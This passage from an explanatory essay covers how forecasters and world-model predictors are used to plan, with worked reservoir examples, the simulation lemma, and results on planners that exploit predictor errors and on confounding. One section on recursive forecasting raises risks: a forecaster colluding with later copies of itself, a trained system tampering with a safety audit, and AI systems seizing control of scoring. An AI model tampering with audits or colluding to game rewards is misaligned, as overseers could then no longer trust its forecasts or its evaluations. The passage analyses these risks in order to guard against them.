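In the simplest case, where TD learning keeps a separate estimate for each state and repeats its updates over the same records until the estimates settle, the result matches a rollout of a one-step model built by counting the transitions in those records. TD learning therefore also needs a state that includes whatever affects the future. It is less flexible than a rollout because, with this update rule, V gives only the value of running the gate as the operators did when they collected the data. A predictor that takes the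 gate setting as an input could at least attempt to estimate the value of a new gate rule.

### Forecasting the next forecast

Arun proposes a related method, called *recursive forecasting*, for Requiem, the imagined model that forecasts well a month ahead but badly three months ahead. On 7 August, the users ask Requiem to predict the forecast it will make on 7 September. In September, they ask it to predict its October forecast, and in October they ask who will win the November election. They score the August and September answers against the following month's answer, and the October answer against the election result, so each score arrives within about a month.

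Suppose that a candidate's chances depend on economic news in September and a debate in October:

| September news | October debate | Chance of both | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 45% | 80% |
| Good | Bad | 15% | 40% |
| Bad | Good | 20% | 50% |
| Bad | Bad | 20% | 20% |

The October forecast should be the chance of winning in the last column. After good economic news, a good debate is three times as likely as a bad one, so the September forecast should be 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40, or 70 per cent. After bad news, a good and a bad debate are equally likely, so the September forecast should be 35 per cent. Good news has a 60 per cent chance, so the August forecast should be 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 35, or 56 per cent. Adding up all four rows of the table gives the same 56 per cent.

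The scoring is meant to encourage these answers. The *Brier score* penalises a forecast by the squared difference between it and the value it is scored against. If Requiem forecasts p and is scored against its next forecast, q, its expected penalty is (p − average of q)² plus the variance of q. Changing p doesn't affect the variance, so the best p is the average of q. An unbiased forecast therefore equals the expected next forecast. For example, if Requiem's expected September forecast is 62 per cent, its August forecast should also be 62 per cent.

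The comparison with the actual result is essential. A model that forecast 50 per cent every month would predict its own later forecasts perfectly, and only the November result would show whether 50 per cent was a good forecast.

Recursive forecasting resembles TD learning with no reward before the result and no discount, but Arun's main aim is to get an honest forecast from a model that could already make one. The proposal assumes that the model acts mainly to get a high score soon after it answers, and wouldn't help with a model that acted simply to please its users. The developers must also convince the model that they will score it as promised. Arun hopes that, if they do, the method might work fairly well even before any training on the scores. Arun reports no experiment testing the proposal.

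A comment on *higher order forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes something similar for human forecasters, who have less incentive to be accurate if they must wait decades for the answer. For questions about dates as distant as 2050, it suggests "chained" forecasts, in which each year's forecast predicts the next year's. The forecasts couldn't be compared with the outcome until 2050, so a shared mistake could pass from one forecast to the next for decades.

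AI developers can avoid some of this waiting by having a model forecast events that have already happened. If its training text stops two years ago, they can ask it about the following two years and score the answers immediately. But the forecast horizon in these examples can't be longer than the gap between the end of the training text and the present.

### When the chain goes wrong

If AI systems could take control of the scoring before the final date, a model might give whatever forecast those systems seemed likely to reward. Arun therefore recommends the method mainly for events that will be settled well before any such takeover. The final measurement must also be hard to tamper with.

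A bias can grow along the chain if each forecast allows for the bias in the next. Suppose the model likes to give optimistic answers, so that it gains an extra reward of b·p for forecasting a probability p. If the next forecast will be q on average, the Brier score leads it to choose

p = q + b/2.

The bias therefore grows linearly with the number of links. With b = 0.02, a true chance of 5 per cent is forecast as 17 per cent after twelve links.

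Under the log score, which rewards the logarithm of the probability given to what happens, the corresponding equation is

p = q + b·p(1 − p).

When p is small, this multiplies the forecast by about 1/(1 − b) at each link, which is why Arun says that the bias grows exponentially. But with b = 0.02, twelve links raise a 5 per cent forecast only to about 6.3 per cent. Exponential growth can start slower than linear growth, and here it also slows as the forecast approaches 100 per cent. Error from a lack of forecasting ability need not grow in this way, because it may affect only the final judgement about the election.

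Arun expects training to correct the bias, since each biased answer will tend to differ from the next forecast. This may take a lot of data. If forecasts typically move by 10 percentage points a month for legitimate reasons, it takes about 400 independent pairs of forecasts for a bias of one point a month to equal two standard errors. Developers could collect these pairs by asking many questions at once.

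A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. In one of Arun's examples, several AI companies ask a model whether their competitors will keep to cautious release schedules. The model predicts that most will speed up. Each company decides there is no point in holding back alone, so they all speed up and the forecast proves accurate.

More than one forecast could be accurate in such a case. Suppose that publishing a 90 per cent chance of a race makes the chance 90 per cent, and publishing 10 per cent makes it 10 per cent. Both forecasts have an expected Brier penalty of 0.09, so the score does not favour the one that makes a race less likely. If publishing 50 per cent would also make the chance 50 per cent, that forecast's expected penalty would be 0.25, so the model would score better by publishing either of the more extreme forecasts.

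Any forecasting method, including a rollout, has this problem if people respond to its forecasts. Developers could ask what would happen in a world where nobody saw the forecast, but Arun notes that such solutions have problems of their own. The problem is worse if the model can act between forecasts, because it can then help make its earlier forecasts come true.

Arun also warns against using recursive forecasts as a target for optimisation. For example, developers might train a second AI system so that the forecaster predicts the system will pass a safety audit. That system could learn to interfere with the audit's measurements instead of becoming safer. The forecaster might also learn to cooperate with later copies of itself to make rewards easier to get, though Arun is unsure how serious this risk is. Asking for a forecast of one fixed plan puts much less pressure on the forecaster than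 searching thousands of plans for the one with the best forecast.

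## When a predictor is good enough to plan with

Operators who have an accurate forecast for one gate rule still have to decide which rule to use. Christiano wrote that many approaches to acting would generalise along with the predictor. Researchers mostly choose actions by searching over action sequences, searching a tree of choices, or training a policy inside the predictor's rollouts.

### From forecasts to actions

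Suppose the operators want to choose how much water to release on each of the next 14 days. They could use the *cross-entropy method*:

1. Draw 300 release schedules at random.
2. Run the predictor through each schedule and score the predicted fortnight.
3. Keep the 30 schedules with the best scores and draw 300 new ones that resemble them.
4. Repeat the scoring and redrawing until there have been 30 rounds, then settle on the schedule that the search has converged on.
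5. Release today's amount, read the gauge tomorrow, and start again.

In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) used these numbers of schedules and rounds to steer a dot through two simulated rooms. Each plan takes 9,000 rollouts. The last step is replanning, though some planners save time by carrying out the whole schedule before observing again.

*Tree search* suits decisions with a few options, such as whether to open or shut a gate, or which move to make in chess. Today's state is the root of the tree, each gate setting leads to a predicted state for tomorrow, and each of those states branches again. The number of branches doubles each day, so the search explores only part of the tree. Each pass starts at the root and follows branches that have scored well or that the search has rarely tried. It adds one new state at the end, estimates the reward that would follow,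 and updates the scores along the path. When time runs out, the planner typically takes the action for today that the search tried most often.

Developers can also train a policy inside the rollouts. The policy acts for some number of steps in the predictor's simulated world, and training makes actions that led to high predicted reward more likely. After many repetitions, the policy can quickly pick an action from the observed state without any search. However, it learns to pursue only the rewards used in training, whereas a search can use a new goal immediately.

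None of these methods has to roll the predictor out to the end of the year. They can stop after two weeks and estimate the value of the state they have reached, for example with the V that temporal-difference learning produces. The predictor then needs to be accurate for only two weeks, but the planning relies on V for everything later.

### The simulation lemma

A policy's *return* is the total reward it earns, with each reward multiplied by the discount γ once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one. If every reward lies between 0 and R_max, the return is at most V_max = R_max(1 + γ + γ² + …) = R_max/(1 − γ).

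The simulation lemma, mentioned earlier as the basis of the standard theory, limits how far a policy's predicted return can be from its true return. In Jiang's version, the gap is at most

V_max/(1 − γ) × the average one-step error on the states that policy visits.

The one-step error here is the absolute difference between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over all next states. This sum is twice the total variation distance. The average gives more weight to states that the policy reaches early. The lemma also assumes that the planner knows the reward for each state and action.

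The bound comes from comparing rollouts that follow the real process for t days and the predictor from then on. At t = 0 the predictor generates the whole rollout, and as t grows the rollout approaches the real process. Moving the switch one day later replaces a single predicted transition with a real one. The return from the next state onward is between 0 and V_max whichever state that is, so the expected return changes by at most V_max times the one-step error, discounted for the delay. Adding up these changes over all values of t gives the factor 1/(1 − γ).

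Suppose γ = 0.99 and rewards are between 0 and 1. Then V_max is 100, and the factor multiplying the error is 100/0.01, or 10,000. An average one-step error of 0.01 gives a bound of 100, which is uninformative because both returns must lie between 0 and 100. An error of 0.0001 gives a bound of 1, which is 1 per cent of the maximum. A slightly more careful derivation halves these bounds, but an error of 0.01 would still be too large to guarantee much.

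The required accuracy also rises with the horizon. A discount of 0.99 makes roughly the next 100 steps count, and 0.9999 makes it roughly the next 10,000. To keep the bound at 1 per cent of the maximum return, the one-step error must fall from 0.0001 to 0.000001. Going from 100 days to 10,000, as in Christiano's example, therefore requires a predictor whose one-day error is a hundred times smaller.

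The hardest condition to satisfy is that the predictor be accurate on the states the policy visits. Suppose its error is 1 when the lake is full and the snow is deep, and 0.0001 otherwise. If those conditions occur together on one day in 1,000 in the records, the average error in the records is about 0.0011. A policy that keeps the gate shut all spring might produce them on one day in five, which raises its average error to about 0.2. The bound is then 2,000, twenty times the maximum return.

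If a policy visits no combination of state and action more than C times as often as the records do, the predictor's average error under that policy is at most C times its average error in the records. In this example C is 200. If the records contain no such days, C is infinite and there is no guarantee. The average under the policy is also over states it visits in the real world, which the operators can't check beforehand. They could estimate these states from a rollout, but that would rely on the predictor they are trying to check.

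### Errors that a planner can tolerate

The simulation lemma bounds the error in a policy's predicted return, but a planner choosing between two gate rules only has to rank them correctly. Even if it ranks them wrongly, the rule it chooses earns at most 2B less than the better one, provided both predicted returns are within B of the true returns. However, a long search tends to select plans whose returns the predictor greatly overestimates.

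A predictor can also be wrong about anything that doesn't affect the reward and still be useful for planning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a world model need not capture every aspect of its environment. A predictor that works from a camera above the reservoir could greatly reduce its average error by drawing clouds more accurately, without helping the operators. The one-step error counts mistakes about clouds and water equally unless someone weights them differently.

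One way to make a predictor ignore details that don't affect reward, such as clouds, is to train it only on rewards. Developers start a rollout from a recorded state, feed in the recorded actions, and penalise the squared difference between the predicted and recorded rewards, without checking the predicted states. Researchers often call this the MuZero loss, after a game-playing system from DeepMind. Jiang shows that when events are random, this loss can favour a false model over the true one, even with unlimited data.

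His counterexample also applies to the reservoir. Suppose tonight's storm will hit either the north valley or the south valley, with equal probability. Tomorrow the operators earn 1 if they open the gate on the side where it rained and 0 if they open the other. In the records, they chose gates at random. A rollout of the true model picks a valley at random, regardless of where the rain fell, so its predicted reward is wrong half the time and its average squared error is 0.5. A false model might instead have the storm always hit a point between the valleys and either gate earn 0.5. Its squared error is always 0.25, so training selects it over the true model. The false model predicts that operators who check where it rained before choosing a gate will earn 0.5, but they would earn 1.

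Replanning also keeps a constant error from accumulating. Without it, the errors of the predictor that is always one centimetre too high add up to 3.65 metres over a year. If the operators instead read the gauge every morning and release the amount predicted to bring the lake to 40 metres, the lake ends every day at 39.99 metres. The one-centimetre error remains because each new plan uses the same biased predictor.

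A bias in the predicted effect of an action can do more damage. In his first test of a released model, Singh accidentally supplied the actions at the wrong scale, so the model underestimated how far each one would move the dot. The dot reached 46 per cent of its goals, compared with 84 per cent after he corrected the scale. In 22 of the 27 failures, it finished farther from the goal than it had started. The planner replanned only after carrying out a plan that used half of the 50 moves allowed.

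A planner that replans still needs a long forecast when today's action has distant consequences. If the operators must decide in March whether to make room for the snowmelt, they need some estimate of what will happen in May, even though they will plan again every morning until then. They can decide on April's releases later, but they can't recover water they release in March.

### Short rollouts from real states

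*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues at Berkeley, 2019) describes a way to train a policy for long tasks using only short forecasts. The team trained simulated robots to keep moving for 1,000 steps. They ran the current policy on the robot and stored the states it reached. They then picked stored states at random, let the policy act inside the predictor for k steps from each one, and used the predicted steps to improve the policy. They called these short forecasts *branched rollouts* because each one branches off from a recorded run. As the policy changed, they collected more data from the robot and retrained the predictor.

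On a hopping robot, the best results came from gradually increasing the rollout length k from 1 to 15, but keeping k at 1 retained much of the benefit. The predictor was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but these trained worse policies, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. On a four-legged robot, the method performed as well after 300,000 real steps as the same policy-training algorithm without a predictor did after 3 million.

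The theory was slower to recommend the predictor. The team's first bound for branched rollouts, taken literally, was best at k = 0, which means never using the predictor. It made a pessimistic assumption about how much accuracy the predictor would lose when the policy changed. In measurements, the predictor's error did rise as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data, but it rose more slowly when the predictor had more training data. So the team derived another bound, which uses the predictor's error on the states that the new policy visits. It limits how far the policy's true return can fall below the estimate from branched rollouts, and it simplifies to

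2R_max[γᵏε_π/(1 − γ)² + kε_m/(1 − γ)],

where ε_m is the predictor's error and ε_π is the largest difference between the old and new policies' choices in any state, both measured as total variation. The first term arises because the rollouts branch off from states that the old policy visited, and it shrinks as they get longer. The second term grows with every predicted step. An extra step therefore lowers the bound only while γᵏε_π is greater than ε_m. With γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.02 and ε_m = 0.01, the best length is 69 steps. If ε_m is above 0.02, the best length is 0.

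Short rollouts can train a policy for a 1,000-step task because the stored states come from all parts of the task, and because the training algorithm learns to estimate the long-run reward that follows each action. The drawback is that the robot has to go through the long task many times. The reservoir's operators could train on two-week rollouts that start from any day in ten years of records, but none of those days would have a blocked outlet. Branched rollouts keep errors from compounding over long forecasts, but a planner can't use them to explore a period that nobody has observed, which Christiano's argument requires.

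### Accurate predictors that plan badly

Several recent world models, including the one that Singh tested, work from camera images. A neural network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and the predictor forecasts how an action will change that list. The planner receives a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted final list is closest to the list for that picture. LeWorldModel, released in 2026, is a common starting point for such work and was trained mainly to make accurate one-step predictions.

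Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One-Step Accuracy*, compared LeWorldModel with a simpler predictor called SALT. SALT multiplies the current list by a matrix and adds a shift, and the action determines both. An error in the list therefore grows or shrinks in a way that depends only on the actions, wherever the rollout has drifted to. The researchers also trained SALT on rollouts of five steps. Its one-step error was between 1.48 and 2.19 times LeWorldModel's, yet its average success rate was higher on all four simulated tasks:

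| Task | Random actions | LeWorldModel | SALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a dot between two rooms | 2% | 91% | 98% |
| Reaching with a two-jointed arm | 12% | 85% | 91% |
| Pushing a block into place | 5% | 87% | 88% |
| Moving a cube with a robot arm | 42% | 67% | 94% |

The difference on the block task is well within the variation between groups of trials. Each figure also comes from a single trained model, so the results don't show how much success would vary between training runs. The two models learn different lists, so their errors aren't in exactly the same units, though the training pushes both towards the same spread of values.

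A planner that scores only the end of a five-step plan depends on the fifth prediction, which may partly explain SALT's advantage in planning. On the block task, SALT's rollout error was higher than LeWorldModel's for the first four steps and lower from the fifth on. But on the cube task, where SALT's planning advantage was greatest, the two models had similar rollout errors over much of the range. LeWorldModel failed 52 of 150 trials on that task, and 35 of those failures involved a plan whose cost, when recomputed from the observed outcome, was more than five times the predicted cost. SALT had three such failures.

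Training a predictor on rollouts matches the way the planner uses it, but this helped only the simpler design, SALT. When Zhang and colleagues trained LeWorldModel on five-step rollouts, its average success fell from 83 to 78 per cent. The same change raised SALT's average from 84 to 93 per cent.

SALT kept its advantage when the planner had to carry out 20 predicted steps before observing again and the goals were four times as far away. With two cubes to place instead of one, though, SALT's success rate was only 54 per cent, and LeWorldModel's fell to 36 per cent, close to the 33 per cent for random actions.

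Singh found a more extreme mismatch when he tried to reproduce LeWorldModel's results in the two rooms. He compared three models: an early one of his own, trained before he had found several undocumented settings, the one that LeWorldModel's developers released, and his corrected version. An error of 1 means that the model did no better than predicting that nothing would move. Each goal was a position that the dot had reached in a recorded run, either 25 or 100 moves after the start, and the planner had 50 moves to get there:

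| Model | One-step error | Near goals reached | Distant goals reached | Average final distance from distant goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early model | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 40.5 |
| Developers' model | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 122.5 |
| Singh's corrected model | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 116.6 |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 111.1 |

Success rose as the error fell for near goals, but the least accurate model did by far the best for distant ones. The two more accurate models reached more of the distant goals than random actions did, but finished farther from the goal on average because they tended to overshoot. Allowing 150 moves raised the early model's success to 80 per cent, while the developers' model reached 14 per cent and the corrected model 26 per cent.

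Longer rollouts can't explain this reversal, because the planner looked the same distance ahead in both tests. Most of the distant goals were beyond the end of its plans, so it had to score each plan by how close to the goal it would finish. Singh suggests that a more accurate predictor may sharpen the differences between plans and so push the search towards extreme actions, but he didn't test this.

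Results from these three models may not generalise. Singh trained each of his own with a single random seed and ran only 50 trials per test. The early model also used one past image instead of three and a different learning rate, so accuracy may not have caused the difference. In another experiment, which he had planned in advance, one model reached goals in the same room 39 percentage points more often than equally distant goals in the other room. Chance would produce such a gap less than once in ten million times. When he repeated the experiment with the corrected model, the difference was 6 points in the other direction and might have been chance, so even a strong result from one model may not hold for another. The two-room results show that choosing a model by its one-step error can select a poor planner, but they don't show that accuracy makes planning worse.

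A planner can also fail because it measures progress badly. Two positions on either side of a wall may look similar and have similar lists of numbers, even if the route between them is long. In *Predictive but Not Plannable*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave LeWorldModel a second network that estimates whether one state can lead to another within a given number of steps. They trained it on recorded runs. If a run took ten steps to get from one position to another, the pair counted as reachable for any limit of ten steps or more, and as unreachable for any lower limit. The planner then favoured routes from which the goal seemed reachable in the steps left.

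On a task with a wall in the way, success rose from 53 to 84 per cent, and the new version did better on four of the five tasks. Li and colleagues had also trained the predictor on longer rollouts, so the estimate of what is reachable may not explain all of the improvement. Singh found that the wall affected how one of his models represented the two rooms. Positions in different rooms were 1.79 times as far apart in the model's lists as positions in the same room with the same physical distance between them.

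### Does acting well require a predictor?

Christiano argued that a good predictor makes competent action possible. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a result in the opposite direction. If an agent is competent at a wide enough range of multi-stage goals, anyone who can observe how it responds to different goals can work out an approximate one-step predictor of its environment.

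The method offers the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose we want to know the chance that opening the gate at 42 metres brings the lake below 41 by morning. The agent must open the gate 100 times, bringing the lake back to 42 metres before each opening. If it starts with action a, it succeeds if the level falls below 41 on at most k of the 100 mornings. If it starts with action b, it succeeds if the level falls below 41 on more than k. A competent agent picks the bet that is more likely to succeed. If the true chance is 30 per cent, it will choose b when k is 10 and a when k is 50, and it will switch near k = 30. The switching point divided by 100 estimates the chance. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives the whole predictor.

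The precision depends on two numbers. The *depth* n is the largest number of sub-goals that the agent can handle in sequence. The failure rate δ says how far it may fall short, so that it achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. If P is the true chance of a transition, the error in the estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With P = 0.3, n = 201 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.05. Deeper goals or fewer failures make the estimate more precise. Even an agent that fails often must contain an accurate predictor if it can handle deep enough goals. But the bound is weak for rare events. With P = 0.001 and the same n and δ, the error can be more than three times P, so an agent could be competent in this sense without having a useful estimate of how often a dam fails.

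The result does not extend to agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is optimal at every goal that must be met immediately after its first action, its choices place no useful limit on any transition probability. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. It will open the gate whether the chances of success are 30 per cent with the gate open and 20 per cent with it shut, or 90 per cent and 1 per cent. Goals with several stages reveal more about the probabilities, because the agent has to weigh how often something will happen over many attempts.

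The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe, and at least two actions. It also assumes that the transition probabilities never change, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the agent always makes the same choice in the same state. Silt violates these assumptions because the transition probabilities change over the years if the state leaves it out, and the lake can never return to its earlier states if the state includes it. The proof also excludes a dam that might burst, since a burst can't be undone, even though avoiding irreversible disasters is one of the main purposes of planning.

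*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions, so the agent may choose at random and may observe only part of the state. For agents that choose at random, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two bets would win half the time on average. That is at least half as often as the best agent, so it would meet a failure rate of one half while revealing nothing about the lake.

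Richens and colleagues prove only that the agent's choices contain the information a one-step predictor needs. They don't show that the agent makes rollouts, or that it learned to predict before it learned to act. They also start from an agent that is already competent at long sequences of goals, whereas Christiano needs to explain how a system trained on short sequences would become competent at long ones.

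## Why plans chosen with a predictor can fall short of its promises

A planner uses the predictor to forecast the results of gate schedules that nobody has tried, then chooses the schedule with the best forecast. The outcome can be worse than forecast even if the predictor passes every test on the operators' records. One reason is that choosing the best forecast favours schedules for which the predictor is too optimistic. Another is that a predictor trained on operators' past decisions can mistake correlation for causation. For example, if operators opened the gate when storms were coming, the predictor may attribute a rise in the lake to the gate when the storm caused it.

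### The plan with the luckiest error

Suppose ten gate schedules would all earn the same profit. The predictor's forecast for each one is wrong by a random amount, too high as often as too low, with a standard deviation of £100,000. The forecasts are right on average, but the planner picks the highest of the ten, which is too high by an average of £154,000. Comparing more schedules makes this worse. If σ is the standard deviation, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the chosen plan falls short of its forecast by these amounts on average:

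| Plans compared | Shortfall |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5σ |
| 100 | 2.5σ |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9σ |

Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

A planner can still gain by choosing the schedule with the highest forecast. Suppose the schedules' true profits also vary, with the same standard deviation σ as the forecast errors. The best of 100 forecasts is then about 3.5σ above the average, and half of that lead reflects higher true profit, so the operators get a schedule about 1.8σ better than average.

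Selection does more harm when the predictor's errors are larger for some plans than for others. Suppose the forecasts for familiar schedules err by £100,000, while those for schedules unlike any in the records err by £400,000. Suppose also that every unfamiliar schedule would really earn £800,000 less than a familiar one. Measured from the true profit of a familiar schedule, the best forecasts are on average:

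| Schedules of each kind | Best familiar forecast | Best unfamiliar forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +£154,000 | −£184,000 |
| 100 | +£251,000 | +£203,000 |
| 1,000 | +£324,000 | +£497,000 |

With ten familiar and ten unfamiliar schedules to choose from, the planner usually picks a familiar one. With a thousand of each, it usually picks an unfamiliar one and loses £800,000, so the longer search leads to a worse choice.

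### Longer plans and stronger searches

Each extra day in a plan doubles the number of possible gate schedules and increases the errors in their forecasts. Suppose that opening and shutting are equally good on every day, and that the predictor's estimate for each option has an independent error with a standard deviation of s. Each day, the planner takes the option with the higher estimate, which is 0.56s too high on average. Over a year, this adds up to 206s, because the planner keeps favouring overestimated options. The forecast for a schedule picked at random would typically be wrong by only √365 × s, or 19s, because most of its daily errors would cancel.

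A strong search also uses the scores of earlier plans to choose which ones to try next. The cross-entropy method, for example, draws new schedules that resemble the best-scoring ones so far. If the predictor makes fast releases of water look slightly too good and very fast releases look much too good, the first round will favour fast releases, the next will try faster ones, and the search will move directly towards the region where the predictor is most wrong.

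David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber documented a case of this in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). They trained a predictor on a version of the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs and the player tries to stay alive, then trained a policy entirely inside the predictor's imitation of the game. In early experiments, the policy learned to move in a way that in some runs stopped the simulated monsters from shooting at all. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the policy as a tiny neural network, so exploiting a predictor does not require a sophisticated planner.

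Ha and Schmidhuber could also adjust how random the predictor's outputs were. At a very low setting, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the player did. A policy trained at that setting usually got a perfect score of 2,100 in the simulated game but did worse than random play in the real one. This fault favoured every policy equally, so selection didn't cause the failure. Increasing the randomness made the simulated game harder than the real one. According to *World Models* (2018), an earlier account of the work, this helped prevent the policy from exploiting the predictor's flaws.

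### Searching longer and doing worse

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often a longer search ruins a plan. Their main test used DINO-WM, a world model that works from images, to plan an agent's route through a door between two rooms. They searched with the cross-entropy method and carried out the current plan in the simulator after every round. Success peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, while the predictor's scores for the plans kept improving.

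The researchers also compared pairs of candidate plans. At round 10, 85 per cent of the predicted difference between two candidates appeared in their true results. By round 20 only 44 per cent did, so the search was choosing between plans mostly on the basis of the predictor's errors.

In seven of the 13 combinations of world model, task and search method tested, the final plan failed on between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier round of the search had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 per cent. Long searches are therefore not always harmful, and the damage depends on whether the predictor has errors that the search can find.

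In the two rooms, the fault came from the training data. The images showed the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions showed it moving only one. The predictor learned both, so it underestimated by half how far an action would move the agent's position, and the search chose actions that were too large. The predictor's error on held-out data looked normal. Singh's mis-scaled actions caused a similar problem, but that mistake was in the test.

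### Remedies and their price

Tian and colleagues compared several remedies on the two-room task, without replanning:

| Remedy | Success of the final plan |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Keep each action within the recorded range | 52% |
| Stop the search early | 56% |
| Penalise disagreement among five predictors | 61% |
| Check that the actions match the predicted states | 76% |
| Correct the positions and retrain | 82% |

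The predictors in an *ensemble*, each trained from a different random start, tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree elsewhere. A planner can average their forecasts and penalize plans on which they differ. If five predictors made fully independent errors, averaging them would cut the shortfall for the best of 1,000 plans from 3.2σ to about 1.4σ. If they shared half of their error variance, the shortfall would still be 2.5σ. Predictors trained on the same records share the errors those records cause, which may explain the modest result in the table. An ensemble of five takes about five times as much computation to train and run as a single predictor.

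Developers can also penalise plans that lead to unfamiliar states. In the earlier example with a thousand schedules of each kind, suppose the planner subtracts twice the typical error from every forecast. The best unfamiliar schedule then drops to −£303,000 and the best familiar one to +£124,000, so the planner chooses correctly. But if one unfamiliar schedule really would earn £500,000 more than the familiar ones, its score would average −£300,000, and the planner would usually reject it too. This penalty keeps a planner close to what people have already done, which is a serious drawback if the aim is to plan for a period that nobody has observed.

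The penalty also needs a reliable measure of unfamiliarity. Tian and colleagues tried scoring plans by how far their predicted final states were from the training data, but this distinguished failures from successes no better than chance, because the search had found plans that the predictor expected to end in states similar to the training data. Scores based on the actions did a little better in the two rooms, where failing plans often used actions outside the recorded range. They hardly helped when a robot arm had to move a cube, because the failing plans combined ordinary actions in a sequence that the predictor got wrong.

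Limiting the search takes little compute, but it misses good plans that a longer search would find, and someone has to decide when to stop. On the cube task, stopping at the best round raised the success rate only from 64 to 68 per cent.

The check in the table uses a second, smaller network to estimate the total action that would take the agent from one predicted state to the next. If the plan contains a different action, the planner lowers the plan's score. The check raised success on the cube task to 79 per cent and added at most 3.1 per cent to the planning time. It did not significantly help planners that rarely lost good plans, and in one of those cases success fell from 67 to 52 per cent.

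Replanning reduces the damage, but the next search can exploit the same fault in the predictor. Even with replanning, the check raised success on the cube task from 70 to 81 per cent.

The planner can also carry out its chosen plan, record what happens, and retrain the predictor on the new data. If the predictor overrated the plan, these data correct the errors that led to that choice. Janner and colleagues' robots learned this way. However, somebody has to live with the results of each bad plan, and the next search may find a different fault in the predictor. The planner can find out within two weeks that it overrated a two-week schedule, but it would need 27 years to find out the same about a 10,000-day plan. Some mistakes, such as letting a dam burst, also leave no chance to try again.

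### A sign or an effect?

A planner can also choose badly between just two options, with unlimited data and no luck involved. Suppose half of all days are stormy. The operators look at the sky and open the gate on 90 per cent of stormy days and 10 per cent of calm ones. The records include the gate setting and whether the lake rose, but not the weather. In 2,000 days, the typical numbers are:

| Weather | Gate | Days | Days the lake rose | Share |
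|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stormy | Open | 900 | 630 | 70% |
| Stormy | Shut | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| Calm | Open | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Calm | Shut | 900 | 180 | 20% |

Opening the gate makes a rise less likely in either kind of weather. But without the weather column, the records show a rise on 635 of the 1,000 days with the gate open and only 275 of the 1,000 with it shut. A predictor trained on them will forecast that opening the gate makes the lake rise. This accurately predicts what happens while the operators are in charge, because an open gate is a good sign of a storm.

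A planner designed to keep the lake low will therefore keep the gate shut every day, because the predictor forecasts that the lake will then rise on only 27.5 per cent of days. But half of all days will be stormy whatever the planner does, so the true figure is 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 20, or 57.5 per cent. If the planner opened the gate every day, the lake would rise less often, on 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 5, or 37.5 per cent of days. The operators also did better than the planner, with the lake rising on 45.5 per cent of days.

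Statisticians call the weather a *confounder*, because it affects both the action and the outcome. They write P(rise | open) for the chance of a rise on days when the gate was open, and P(rise | do(open)) for the chance if someone opens it regardless of the weather. The two formulas differ only in how they weight the weather:

P(rise | open) = Σ P(rise | open, weather) × P(weather | open)

P(rise | do(open)) = Σ P(rise | open, weather) × P(weather)

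Each sum covers both kinds of weather. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains that selecting the records with a particular action also changes the mix of unrecorded causes. Here, storms occur on 50 per cent of all days but on 90 per cent of days with an open gate.

More records of the same kind can't solve the problem. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves this with a simple case. A demonstrator tosses a coin, which the records omit, and chooses action 1 on heads and action 0 on tails. In one world the outcome always matches the action, and in another it matches the coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Both worlds produce identical records, in which action and outcome always match. But someone who chose action 1 without looking at the coin would get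 outcome 1 every time in the first world and half the time in the second.

Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, measured the effect in simulations. As they strengthened a hidden cause, the squared error under intervention rose from 0.043 to 16.3 for a predictor trained on records, but stayed at about 0.040 for one that knew the true causal structure. In another test, the gap between the two predictors grew from 1.3 to 4.8 as the rollouts got longer.

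Their tests with language-model agents are less conclusive. On simulated household tasks, an agent succeeded 37 per cent of the time with a predictor based on records and 50 per cent with their causal method. But it succeeded only 43 per cent of the time with the true causal structure, against 42 per cent with no world model. Giving the agent the true causal structure evidently wasn't enough to make it use that structure well.

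### Taking one's own choice as evidence

The same confusion can arise when a model generates its own actions. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) studied *sequence models*, which learn to predict what comes next in a record of alternating actions and observations. Developers can turn such a model into a policy by having it take the actions it predicts an expert would choose, as Foster and colleagues' imitators do. The confusion arises when the expert knew something that the model doesn't.

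Ortega and colleagues begin with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's record learns that each box is chosen half the time and that a prize always follows. When the model acts, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. But in the training data, the expert opened box 1 only when the prize was in it. After opening box 1, the model therefore predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*.

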